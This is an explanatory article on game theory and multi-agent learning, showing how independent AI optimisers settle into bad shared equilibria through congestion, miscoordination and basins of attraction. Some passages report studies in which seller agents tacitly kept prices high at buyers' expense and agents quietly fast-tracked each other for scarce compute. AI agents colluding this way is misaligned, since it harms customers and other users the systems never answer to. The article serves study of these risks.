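# How independently optimising AI systems can settle on a shared bad equilibrium without coordinating

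## What is a shared bad equilibrium?

When several AI systems act in the same environment, the result each one gets depends partly on what the others do. A shared bad equilibrium is a state of the group that each system's own optimisation keeps in place, even though another feasible state would be better for the group or for people outside it. The systems can reach it without exchanging messages and without anyone intending it. The concept comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

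*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to the same rate-limited service. An assistant can hold back, which helps to keep the service available, or request heavily, which gets more for its own user. If too many request heavily, the service throttles its traffic and everyone waits longer. The assistants cannot identify one another or negotiate over usage. If only one assistant holds back, its user gets less and the service stays slow.

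*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar failure among the risks of groups of agents built on language models, in which agents that compete for a limited resource can congest it. For example, suppose a shared pool of computing power has a capacity of 20 units, and overloading it wastes part of that capacity. If five agents request 8 units each, the total of 40 exceeds the capacity, and after throttling each agent receives only 2. If they had requested 4 units each, the requests would have fitted and each agent would have received all 4. But no agent can prevent the overload by reducing only its own request, because the other four requests already add up to 32.

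### The basic terms

Game theory calls each decision-maker a player. The players here are optimisers, systems that adjust their behaviour to raise their own score. An optimiser that adjusts from experience is a learner. A payoff is the score a player receives from a given combination of all players' actions. The joint state is the behaviour of all the optimisers at one moment.

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff available, given what the others are doing. If every player is playing a best response, the joint state is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it, because the definition covers only changes by a single player, not changes that several players make together.

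An equilibrium is bad only in comparison with another possible state. One such state is the social optimum, the joint state with the highest total payoff for everyone counted. Willis and colleagues use this total as their measure, defining social welfare as the sum of all players' rewards over all rounds. A stricter standard is the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. A state that allows no such change is Pareto-optimal, and the set of these states is the Pareto frontier.

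### Two payoff tables

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also tells a story about caps that fits these numbers exactly. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each would prefer the other's colour. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each person values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If both give, each ends up with 3. If both keep, each has 1. If only one gives, the giver has 0 and the other person has 4.

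If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row a higher payoff in both cases, so cooperating is a dominated action, meaning one that gives a lower payoff than some other action whatever the others do. The same holds for Column. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 3 and would be a Pareto improvement. According to the encyclopedia entry, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, not the other's payoffs or even whether the other is rational.

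The table also shows that a move to the social optimum is not always a Pareto improvement. If Row defects while Column cooperates, the total payoff is 4. Moving from there to mutual cooperation raises the total to 6, the social optimum, but lowers Row's payoff by 1 unit.

The stag hunt has a different structure. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The story goes back to Rousseau, and *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) uses the payoffs below.

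| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each hunter does best by matching the other. Hunting stag yields 4 if the other also hunts stag and 0 if not, while hunting hare yields 3 either way. There are therefore two equilibria, a good one where both hunt stag and get 4 each, and a worse one where both hunt hare and get 3 each. In the hare equilibrium, neither hunter is exploiting the other, and each would gladly switch if the other did. They stay because switching is risky, since a hunter who switches alone gets nothing. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so hunts hare.

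Players in the two tables can end up in the bad state for different reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma the good state is not an equilibrium, so players who reached it would each gain by leaving. In the stag hunt a group that reached the good state would stay there, but whether it gets there depends on where it starts (its basin of attraction, in dynamics).

### Bad for whom?

In both tables the loss falls on the players themselves, but it can also fall on people who are not playing. Huang and colleagues report that seller agents with no explicit communication channel between them drifted into strategies that kept prices high. This benefited the sellers, and high prices may even be the social optimum if only sellers are counted. The outcome is bad only when buyers are counted too.

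An equilibrium that is bad for the players but good for outsiders is just as common. In a prisoner's dilemma between two shops, cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting. The equilibrium, mutual defection, is bad for the shops but gives their customers lower prices. Competition law exists largely to keep sellers in that equilibrium. A claim that a group of AI systems has settled on a bad outcome is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose payoffs are being counted.

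Sometimes an equilibrium benefits some agents in the group and harms others. Huang and colleagues also studied agents competing for a scarce, cheap tier of computing time, and found that two agents could tacitly fast-track each other while the rest waited. The group as a whole could end up better or worse off.

The better state must also be feasible. When five agents share the pool of 20 units, a fair benchmark is 4 units each rather than the 8 each asked for, because the pool cannot supply 40 units however the agents behave.

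### What "without coordination" rules out

The phrase has at least three meanings, and they come apart in practice.

In the most literal sense, "without coordinating" means that the optimisers cannot send each other messages, as with the assistants in the rate-limited service. Their behaviour can still be correlated. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two systems' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through explicit communication. For example, two assistants running on the same model might both send many requests at the same moment for the same reason, without communicating.

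A group can also have a communication channel but no agreement. Skyrms quotes David Hume's example of two men who row a boat together although "they have never given promises to each other". Each rows because the other does. Rowing is the good equilibrium of a stag hunt, but without promises the men could also be in the bad one, in which both sit still.

In the strictest sense, "without coordinating" means that no optimiser conditions its behaviour on what the others did. In *Regret testing*, Foster and Young (2006) call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's strategy does not depend on the opponent's payoffs, and radically uncoupled if it depends on neither the opponent's payoffs nor actions. The opponent still affects a radically uncoupled learner, but only through the learner's own payoffs, much as an assistant might detect that its requests are slow without any record of who else is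 sending requests.

Foster and Young construct simple learning rules that ignore the other player's payoffs yet come arbitrarily close to Nash equilibrium in any finite two-person game. But Hart and Mas-Colell's *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* proves that no such uncoupled dynamics are guaranteed to converge to Nash equilibrium, even when the game has only one. Optimisers of this kind can therefore come close to equilibrium play without being certain to converge on it.

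Conditioning can change the game. Skyrms considers two players who repeat a prisoner's dilemma, with a 0.6 chance of another round each time. He allows two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good (a trigger strategy). With the payoffs in the table above, two trigger players each get 3 per round over an average of 2.5 rounds, for an expected total of 7.5. A constant defector who meets a trigger player gets 4 once and then 1 per round, for an expected total of 5.5. Two constant defectors expect 2.5 each, and a trigger player who meets a constant defector expects 1.5. It is now an equilibrium for both players to use the trigger strategy and also for both to always defect, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. The game changes only because one player's action depends on what the other did before.

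Even if an experimenter forbids messages and agreements, the systems may therefore still be able to do something that works like a threat. A pricing program can do this if it takes its rival's last price as an input, and tests for collusion depend on this possibility.

### Q-learning and independent learners

Much of the research on this subject uses Q-learning, a learning rule that keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In the simplest version, which has no changing external state, a learner that takes action a and receives reward r updates its estimate Q(a) as follows:

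Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a))

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far each new reward moves the estimate. A stag hunter might have an estimate of 4 for the stag and a learning rate of 0.1. If the partner switches to hares, the next stag hunt gives a reward of 0 and the estimate drops to 3.6. A second failure lowers it to 3.24. A third lowers it to about 2.92, which is below the hare's value of 3, so the learner switches to hares too.

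A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover that another was better, so it also needs to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best to learn their value. The most common method is epsilon-greedy, in which the learner picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. Designers often shrink ε over time so that the learner explores more at first and less later.

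This works well for a single learner in a stable environment. If the learner keeps trying every action and λ falls slowly enough, its estimates converge to the true values. This guarantee no longer holds when there are other learners, because they are part of each learner's environment and they keep changing. An estimate of the stag's value that was accurate last week is out of date if the partner has since switched to hunting hares.

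Exploration by the other learners also adds noise. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, give the probability that at least one of n learners is exploring at a given moment as 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With twenty learners that each explore 10 per cent of the time (ε = 0.1), this probability is about 88 per cent.

In the stag hunt, this helps keep the worse equilibrium in place. Suppose two epsilon-greedy learners with ε at 0.1 both hunt hare. Each tries the stag by chance in one round out of 20, but both try it together in only one round out of 400. About 19 of every 20 attempts are therefore solitary and yield no reward. Each learner estimates that hunting stag is nearly worthless, which is accurate given how the other is playing.

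The term "independent learner" comes from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). It means an agent that updates its estimates from its own actions and rewards alone. A joint-action learner also observes what the other agents did and keeps a value for every combination of actions. Independent learners need far fewer resources. For seven agents with six actions each, Matignon and colleagues count 42 values for the whole group, while a single joint-action learner would need 6^7, or 279,936. Independent learning is also often the only practical option, since a robot or a piece of software may have no reliable way to observe what the others did.

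Claus and Boutilier studied games in which all players receive the same reward, so any failure must come from the learning rather than from conflicting interests. In one of them, the penalty game, two agents each choose among actions A, B and C. If both choose A, or both choose C, each receives 10. If both choose B, each receives 2. If one chooses A and the other C, both are penalised, and all other combinations give 0. With a penalty of 100, while an agent's partner is still choosing at random, A and C each average −30 for that agent and B averages about 0.67. Both agents therefore move towards B, which makes B look better still to the other, and they stay there, receiving 2 each instead of 10. B looks best at the start whenever the penalty exceeds 8.

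Claus and Boutilier also proved that both kinds of learner reach some equilibrium in these common-reward games with probability approaching 1, if exploration fades in the right way. The proof does not guarantee that the equilibrium is a good one. Fading exploration also makes an equilibrium harder to leave, because leaving generally takes many exploratory moves close together, which becomes less and less likely. Observing the other agent did not help much by itself, since joint-action learners using ordinary exploration also settled on B in some runs. They reliably reached the reward of 10 only when Claus and Boutilier biased their exploration towards actions that could give a high reward if the partner matched them. This method needs values for joint actions, which an independent learner does not have.

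### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds, based on what the agents want and what their designers or society want from them. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective. Conflict is any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose objectives partly differ. This is much broader than the everyday meaning and includes a depleted fishery as well as a war. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as in markets.

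Shared bad equilibria fall into all three categories. The penalty game is pure miscoordination. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and the overloaded service are both conflict. High prices among sellers count as collusion, although Hammond and colleagues concede that intent is hard to ascribe to simple algorithms. The hare equilibrium is harder to classify. It is conflict on the strict definition because the hunters' payoffs are not identical, but their interests overlap so much that it looks much more like miscoordination.

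The scheme also covers failures that are not equilibria. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. This failure is serious, but it is not an equilibrium, because either model could end it by switching sides. If the two were still learning, one of them probably would.

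Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want and more capable agents may make the result worse.

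## Why can separate optimisers make everyone worse off?

A simplified version of the rate-limited service makes the loss easy to calculate. N optimisers share the service, and each chooses how much of it to use. Let x_i be the amount that optimiser i uses and X the total. The service slows down as it fills, so each unit of use is worth 1 − X, and optimiser i earns

x_i(1 − X)

A unit is worth 1 when the service is empty and nothing when X reaches 1. Above 1, the payoff is negative, as if sending a request that fails were worse than sending none. The course slides *A Whirlwind Tour of Game Theory* describe almost the same game in terms of sharing bandwidth, but in their version an overload brings the network down and everyone gets zero.

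### The cost that falls on others

Suppose an optimiser raises its use by a tiny amount. It earns 1 − X on the extra use, but the extra traffic also slows the service, which costs it x_i on the use it already had. Its payoff therefore changes at the rate

1 − X − x_i

and it gains by using more as long as this is positive. The total payoff of the group is X(1 − X), which changes at the rate

1 − 2X

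The first rate exceeds the second by X − x_i, the combined use of everyone else. The slowdown affects them too, but the score of the optimiser that caused it does not include their loss. A penalty of X − x_i per extra unit would make the score account for that loss, but the game has no such penalty.

At equilibrium no optimiser can gain by changing its own use, so 1 − X − x_i = 0 for each of them. They therefore all use the same amount x, and solving x = 1 − Nx gives x = 1/(N+1). Each earns 1/(N+1)², for a total of N/(N+1)². The group would do best at X = 1/2, with a total of 1/4, so the equilibrium yields a fraction 4N/(N+1)² of the best possible total.

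| Optimisers | Total use at equilibrium | Payoff each at equilibrium | Payoff each at the optimum, shared equally | Equilibrium total as share of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 4% |

A single optimiser loses nothing, because there are no others to slow down. The loss grows with N because each optimiser bears a smaller share of the congestion it causes. With a hundred optimisers, the service is so congested that it is worth almost nothing to any of them. The same gap between private and group incentives underlies the commons problems that researchers set for language-model agents.

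Moving to the optimum with equal shares would be a Pareto improvement for any group of two or more, but the group would not stay there. Ten optimisers at the optimum use 0.05 each and earn 0.025 each. If one switches alone to its best response, it uses 0.275 and earns about 0.076, roughly three times as much. Each of the other nine drops to about 0.014, so together they lose twice what the first one gains.

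With two optimisers and only two permitted levels of use, the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma. Let the low level be 1/4, which is half of the optimal total, and the high level 1/3, which is the equilibrium amount. In units of 1/144, each optimiser gets 18 if both use the low level and 16 if both use the high level. If they differ, the heavier user gets 20 and the lighter one 15. Each optimiser gets more from high use whichever level the other chooses, so low use is a dominated action.

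### Small steps lead to the bad state

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot studied the same equations in 1838 as a model of competition between firms. In his version, x_i is the quantity that firm i produces and 1 − X is the market price. At equilibrium, ten firms sell at a price of about 0.09, which is good for their customers but earns the firms less as a group than the most profitable price, 0.50.

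Cournot's model with a straight-line demand curve is a potential game, meaning that one common function rises whenever any single player improves its own payoff. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, gives this function, and for the shared service it becomes

Φ = Σ x_i − Σ x_i² − Σ_{i<j} x_i x_j

The last sum runs over all pairs of optimisers. Differentiating Φ with respect to x_i gives 1 − X − x_i, which is the rate that optimiser i follows. If all the optimisers take small steps along their own gradients at the same time, the group climbs Φ, although none of them calculates it. Φ is shaped like a dome whose only peak is the equilibrium, so the group reaches the equilibrium from any starting point.

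Total payoff peaks at a lower level of use than Φ does. When ten optimisers use equal amounts, Φ equals X − 0.55X² and rises until total use X reaches about 0.91, while total payoff equals X − X² and starts to fall once X passes 0.5. Suppose the ten start from zero, and each changes its use every round by 0.01 times the gradient of its own payoff. Total use passes 0.5 in the seventh round, when total payoff is close to its maximum of 0.25. Total payoff falls to 0.15 after 20 rounds and to 0.09 after 40, close to its final value of 0.083. In every round, each optimiser moves in the direction that would raise its own payoff if the others kept their use fixed.

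Better exploration could help the learners in the penalty game reach a better outcome. In the shared service, more skill at the individual task would not help, because the learners already have accurate gradients and reach the only equilibrium.

### Large steps make it worse

The argument depends on small steps. Suppose instead that each optimiser jumps straight to its best response, which is half the capacity the others leave free. If they take turns, they still reach the equilibrium, because every jump raises Φ. If they all jump at once, each responds to a level of use that the others are about to change.

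With three optimisers, the equilibrium is 0.25 each. If all three start at 0.2, then for each optimiser the other two use 0.4 between them, so each jumps to 0.3. The other two then use 0.6, so each goes back to 0.2, and the cycle repeats forever. With four optimisers, the equilibrium is 0.2 each. If all four start at 0.21, they move to 0.185, then 0.2225, then about 0.166, and the swings grow by half each time.

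Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz give the general rule in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*. In each round, differences between participants halve, but the gap between total use and its equilibrium value is multiplied by −(N−1)/2, where N is the number of participants. That factor is −1/2 for two participants, −1 for three and −3/2 for four. Palander published the result in Swedish in 1939, and Theocharis rediscovered it twenty years later.

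Swings cannot grow without limit, because use cannot fall below zero. Cánovas and colleagues included this limit and proved that with more than four identical participants, almost every start ends in the same two-round cycle. Everyone uses nothing in one round, then responds to the empty service by using 1/2, the ideal amount for a sole user, in the next. Ten optimisers would then demand five times the capacity, and under the payoff formula each would lose 2 in that round, whereas each would gain a little under 0.01 at equilibrium. The only exceptions are starts where total use already equals its equilibrium value, and the probability of hitting one by chance is zero. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, allowed costs to differ between firms and showed that simultaneous best responses still end in either equilibrium or a two-round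 cycle.

The small-step and large-step results are consistent because a full best response in this game is a gradient step of size 1/2, and simultaneous gradient steps by N optimisers are sure to converge only if their size is below 2/(N+1). With full best responses, two optimisers meet that condition, three are exactly at the limit, and four exceed it. Ten optimisers would have to move less than about 36 per cent of the way to their best responses in each round. A step size that works well for two optimisers can therefore be unstable with more, and testing one optimiser alone would not reveal this.

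### Braess's paradox

In the shared service, the loss grows as more optimisers join. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a fixed group of drivers can also end up worse off when their road network improves.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, and each can go through town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on it. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road, but with the wide one first. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

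Now a planner adds a link from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to try Start–A–B–End uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes, so others follow. Once everyone has switched, each narrow road carries all 4,000 drivers and takes 40 minutes, so the trip takes 80. HEGL's *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem* shows that a lone driver who returns to an old route needs 85 minutes, so going back does not help.

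A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, even with every driver on it, and a wide road always takes 45. The new route therefore beats both old ones by at least 5 minutes, whatever the other drivers do. The link makes the old routes dominated actions and creates a prisoner's dilemma with 4,000 players.

The link can be useful if a planner assigns the routes. Sending 500 drivers across it and dividing the rest equally between the old routes would bring the average trip down to about 64.7 minutes. But the 500 would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would take 67.5, and each of those 3,500 could save time by joining the 500. The group can therefore get this gain only if it can keep most of its members off the faster route.

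### The price of anarchy

Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou asked in *Worst-case Equilibria* how much performance the internet loses because its users and service providers act selfishly and no authority manages them. They distinguished this loss, which comes from a lack of coordination, from the losses caused by a lack of information or computing power, which computer scientists already studied.

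The usual measure is the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the social optimum. *Distributed control and game design* (2019), which applies game theory to machines that engineers program, defines it as the total payoff at the worst equilibrium divided by that at the optimum. This ratio lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a larger loss. Work on traffic and networks usually measures costs instead of payoffs, so the price of anarchy there is at least 1 and a higher value means a larger loss. The price of stability makes the same comparison using the best equilibrium.

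The shared service has only one equilibrium, so its price of anarchy and price of stability are equal, at 0.33 with ten optimisers. Both are also 0.33 in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the two caps. In the stag hunt, the price of anarchy is 0.75 (a total of 6 against 8), but the price of stability is 1. Unlike the stag hunters, the users of the shared service have no better equilibrium to reach unless the game changes.

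In Braess's network with the link, the price of anarchy is 80 divided by 64.7, or about 1.24. This is close to the maximum for networks of its type. When delay rises linearly with traffic, *Learning in Games* (2016) gives a limit of 1.33 for very many small users and 2.5 for users large enough to affect the delay individually.

No such constant limits the loss in the shared service, since 4N/(N+1)² falls towards zero as N grows. One reason for the difference is that the amount of traffic in a routing game is fixed, because every driver makes one trip and chooses only the route. In the shared service the optimisers also choose how much to use, so a larger group can fill the service until almost no value is left.

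### What learning without regret guarantees

The price of anarchy describes equilibria, and learners may not be at one. A weaker assumption about their behaviour turns out to be enough for many of the same limits. Regret is how much more a learner would have earned by following a specified alternative, which in this case is the best single action in hindsight. If f_t(x) is the payoff from action x in round t and x_t is the action actually taken, regret after T rounds is

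R_T = max_x Σ f_t(x) − Σ f_t(x_t)

A learner has vanishing regret, or "no regret", if R_T grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round falls to zero. Many standard algorithms guarantee this no matter how the other players behave, and some do so using only the learner's own observed payoffs.

When every learner has vanishing regret, average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions from which no learner would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others went on as before. For example, suppose two assistants each choose between morning and afternoon for a large job, and each earns 1 if they choose different times and 0 if they clash. On half of the days the first assistant takes the morning and the second takes the afternoon, and on the other half they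 swap. This pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium because each assistant earns 1 every day, whereas committing to either time would earn it only 1/2 on average. The assistants don't need to exchange messages to reach it, because their actions can become correlated through the shared history of play.

Tim Roughgarden, a computer scientist, found a way to limit the loss for all such outcomes at once. Take any joint state s and compare it with the social optimum s*. Let each player in turn switch alone from its part in s to its part in s*, and add up the costs that the switching players would face. Write C for the total cost of a joint state. The game is smooth, with constants λ and μ, if this sum is never more than

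λC(s*) + μC(s)

where μ is less than 1. (The full definition requires this for every pair of joint states.) At an equilibrium no player gains by switching, so C(s) is at most the sum, and therefore at most λC(s*) + μC(s). Rearranging gives

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*)

The 2.5 for larger users comes from λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, and the 1.33 for very small ones from λ = 1 and μ = 1/4.

The only fact about the players that the proof uses is that none of them would have done better by switching to a fixed action. Learners with vanishing regret satisfy this on average in the long run, so the same limit applies to them even if their behaviour never settles down. A commentary on Roughgarden's work in Communications of the ACM explains that a limit for coarse correlated equilibria automatically covers narrower kinds of equilibrium, including Nash equilibria.

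However, Shi and Zhang (2019) point out in *No-Regret Learning in Cournot Games* that a coarse correlated equilibrium can include actions that are plainly poor for the player who takes them. They prove that in Cournot games, learners with vanishing regret converge to the only Nash equilibrium if price falls in a straight line or ever more steeply as output rises, and production costs meet similar conditions. Their average play converges, and so does their actual play, except in a vanishing share of rounds. The shared service meets these conditions if each unit of use carries a small cost and overloading makes a unit worthless instead of harmful. Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav (2009) had already shown that certain regret-minimising procedures converge in linear Cournot games, where simple best responses can diverge.

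Shi and Zhang calculate that the guaranteed error shrinks with the number of rounds T, as T^(−1/4) for a standard algorithm that observes only payoffs and as T^(−1/2) for one that also receives gradients. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many rounds with the first algorithm and 4 times as many with the second. Better feedback brings the optimisers sooner to a state that is bad for the service's users, in which ten optimisers together get a third of what they could have had.

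All ten optimisers would also have zero regret. Regret measures how much more a learner would have earned by taking another action while everyone else acted the same. An optimiser that used less would have earned less, because the other nine would still have filled the service. Regret omits the same term as each optimiser's gradient, so low regret is no evidence that a group is doing well.

The guarantees also depend on stable conditions. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) states the standard result for auctions and similar mechanisms, which assumes a fixed set of players whose valuations stay the same, and extends it to valuations that change at random from round to round. Applying the guarantees to a service whose users come and go needs a further argument.

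Outcomes are harder to predict in games whose equilibria differ widely in quality. Suppose the stag in the stag hunt is worth 400 to each hunter instead of 4. Two hunters who always catch hares still have no regret, because a hunter who had gone after the stag alone would have got nothing. They earn 3 each, less than one per cent of the 400 they could have earned. Two hunters who always catch the stag also have no regret. Any limit on losses that covers both pairs must therefore allow a loss of more than 99 per cent, which makes it far too weak to predict how a particular pair will do.

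In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) study a smoothed form of Q-learning. They prove that its regret stays bounded when the payoff includes the value of exploring, but they use other tools to analyse games whose equilibria perform very differently. They show that, for an arbitrarily large factor, there are potential games in which a period of exploration multiplies every agent's eventual payoff by at least that factor, and others in which it divides that payoff by at least as much.

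Optimisers that each choose how much to explore can end up with a lower combined reward. In *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) modelled two foraging animals as epsilon-greedy learners on a line of sites. Both start at a small reward at one end, unaware of a larger one at the other end, and they split the reward whenever they occupy the same site. If both stay, neither finds the larger reward. If both explore and find it, they split it and neither collects the smaller one. The pair would often collect more in total if one explored and the other stayed. But when each forager adjusted its own exploration rate by local best responses, pairs often ended up with both exploring or both staying.

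## What do attractor and basin of attraction mean for a group of learners?

Both outcomes of the stag hunt are Nash equilibria in which the hunters have zero regret, so neither concept predicts which one a group will reach. That depends on where the learners start and how they adjust. The terms for describing this come from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change according to a rule.

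A dynamical system has a set of possible states and a rule that gives the next state from the current one. For a group of learners, the state is the joint state, usually written as the probability that each learner takes each action. The learning rules together determine how the joint state changes, and the path it follows from a given start is called a trajectory.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, call a set of joint states attracting if it has a surrounding region that no trajectory leaves and in which every trajectory converges to the set. They define an attractor as an attracting set with no smaller attracting set inside it. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the group converges to it.

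The surrounding region matters because a group can stay at a state that would not draw it back after a small change. The stag hunt has a third equilibrium, in which each hunter goes for the stag with probability 3/4. Hunting stag then yields 4 × 3/4 = 3 on average, the same as hunting hare, so neither hunter can gain by changing. But if both become slightly more likely to hunt stag, hunting stag yields more than hunting hare, and both shift further towards it. This equilibrium is not an attractor, and learners are very unlikely to end up there.

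### The replicator equation

Much of the theory uses one rule, the replicator equation. For each action i,

ẋ_i = x_i (r_i − r̄)

Here x_i is the share of the group that uses action i or, for a single learner, the probability of taking it. The dot means rate of change, r_i is the action's current payoff, and r̄ is the average payoff over all the actions in use. An action spreads if its payoff is above the average and declines if it is below. Because of the factor x_i, an action that nobody uses stays unused. In the limit of very small steps, the equation describes multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm that multiplies each action's weight by a factor that rises with its payoff.

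Suppose members of a large population meet in random pairs to hunt, and let x be the share that hunts stag. A stag hunter meets another with probability x and so earns 4x on average, while a hare hunter always earns 3. The replicator equation becomes

ẋ = x(1 − x)(4x − 3)

The sign depends only on the last factor. Below x = 0.75 the share of stag hunters falls until everyone hunts hare, and above it the share rises until everyone hunts stag. A population that starts with 70 per cent stag hunters therefore ends up with none, even though hunting stag is the better action.

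*Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) gives the general rule that if a stag is worth 1 and a hare is worth a, the border between the basins lies at x = a, where x is the share of the population hunting stag. The good outcome has the larger basin only if a hare is worth less than half a stag. Skyrms says a population that already hunts hare can't switch to stag under these dynamics, because hunting hare yields more near that state and the population returns to it.

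### Larger groups have a smaller good basin

Now suppose the hunters go out in tens and catch the stag only if all ten take part. If x is the share of stag hunters in the population, a stag hunter's nine partners all hunt stag with probability x⁹, so hunting stag yields an average payoff of 4x⁹. This equals the payoff of 3 from hunting hare when x is about 96.9 per cent, which is the border between the two basins. A population with 96 per cent stag hunters therefore moves towards hunting hare, because hunting stag yields only 2.77, while one with 97 per cent moves towards hunting stag, which yields 3.04. Ten separate learners that all start with the same probability of hunting stag follow the same equation.

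For a group of n, the border is 0.75 raised to the power 1/(n − 1):

| Hunters needed | Stag hunters needed at the start | Share of the range that leads to the stag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 87% | 13% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

As the group grows, the good outcome remains an equilibrium and an attractor and still pays each hunter 4 instead of 3, but its basin shrinks. To keep the basin's border at 75 per cent for ten hunters, the stag would have to be worth about 40 to each of them. Skyrms finds the same difficulty in David Hume, who wrote that two neighbours may agree to drain a shared meadow but that a thousand people could not.

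*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) confirms that the two-player pattern, with two stable end states and one unstable border, holds for groups of any size if the shared benefit requires every member to take part. If the benefit requires only some of the members, full cooperation is no longer stable, because any one member can withdraw, keep their own contribution and still receive the benefit.

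### Basins depend on the learners as well as the game

One number can describe a whole population when pairing is random, but two separate learners need two numbers, one for each learner's probability of hunting stag. Their possible starting points therefore fill a square. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) calculates the exact area of each basin for a stag hunt in which the border between the basins passes through the point where both probabilities are 2/3. The stag basin covers about 26 per cent of the square.

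With the payoffs used here, the border passes through 3/4 and the same method gives 3/4 − 3π/16, or about 16 per cent. The border is a curve, so one learner's high starting point can make up for the other's lower one. If the first learner starts at 70 per cent, the pair reaches the stag when the second starts at 85 per cent but not at 78 per cent.

An area of 16 per cent means a 16 per cent chance only if every starting point is equally likely. Designers choose how to initialise their systems, and learners that share a starting configuration may all begin in the same corner of the square. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes treating a game as a map from a probability distribution over starting points to a distribution over final outcomes, so that predictions for the same game can differ between populations of learners that start differently.

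A basin's borders depend on the learning rules as well as the game. Suppose the learners that start at 70 and 85 per cent best-respond simultaneously, the rule that made users of the shared service oscillate. The first faces a partner at 85 per cent and chooses stag, while the second faces one at 70 per cent and chooses hare. They then swap choices every round, whereas under the replicator equation the same pair settles on stag. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* cites a more extreme result by Golman and Page, in which an equilibrium's basin can be arbitrarily small under one learning rule and arbitrarily large under another.

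### Adding exploration

The replicator equation has no exploration. Smooth Q-learning, a continuous approximation of Q-learning, adds it as a second term. In the form given by *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023), each learner follows

ẋ_i / x_i = (r_i − r̄) − T (ln x_i − Σ_j x_j ln x_j)

The left side is the percentage growth of action i. The first bracket on the right is the replicator equation again and represents exploitation, the shift towards whichever action currently brings the highest reward. The second bracket is the logarithm of the action's probability minus the average logarithm. For a rarely used action this difference is strongly negative, so the minus sign in front makes the term raise the action's growth. The exploration rate T sets the strength of this effect. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) notes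 that at T = 0 the term disappears, leaving the standard replicator equation.

When T is above zero, the learners settle where each action's probability is proportional to exp(r_i/T). Game theorists call this a quantal response equilibrium. Better actions have higher probabilities, but no action's probability is zero. As T falls toward zero, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria, and as T rises, they approach uniformly random choice.

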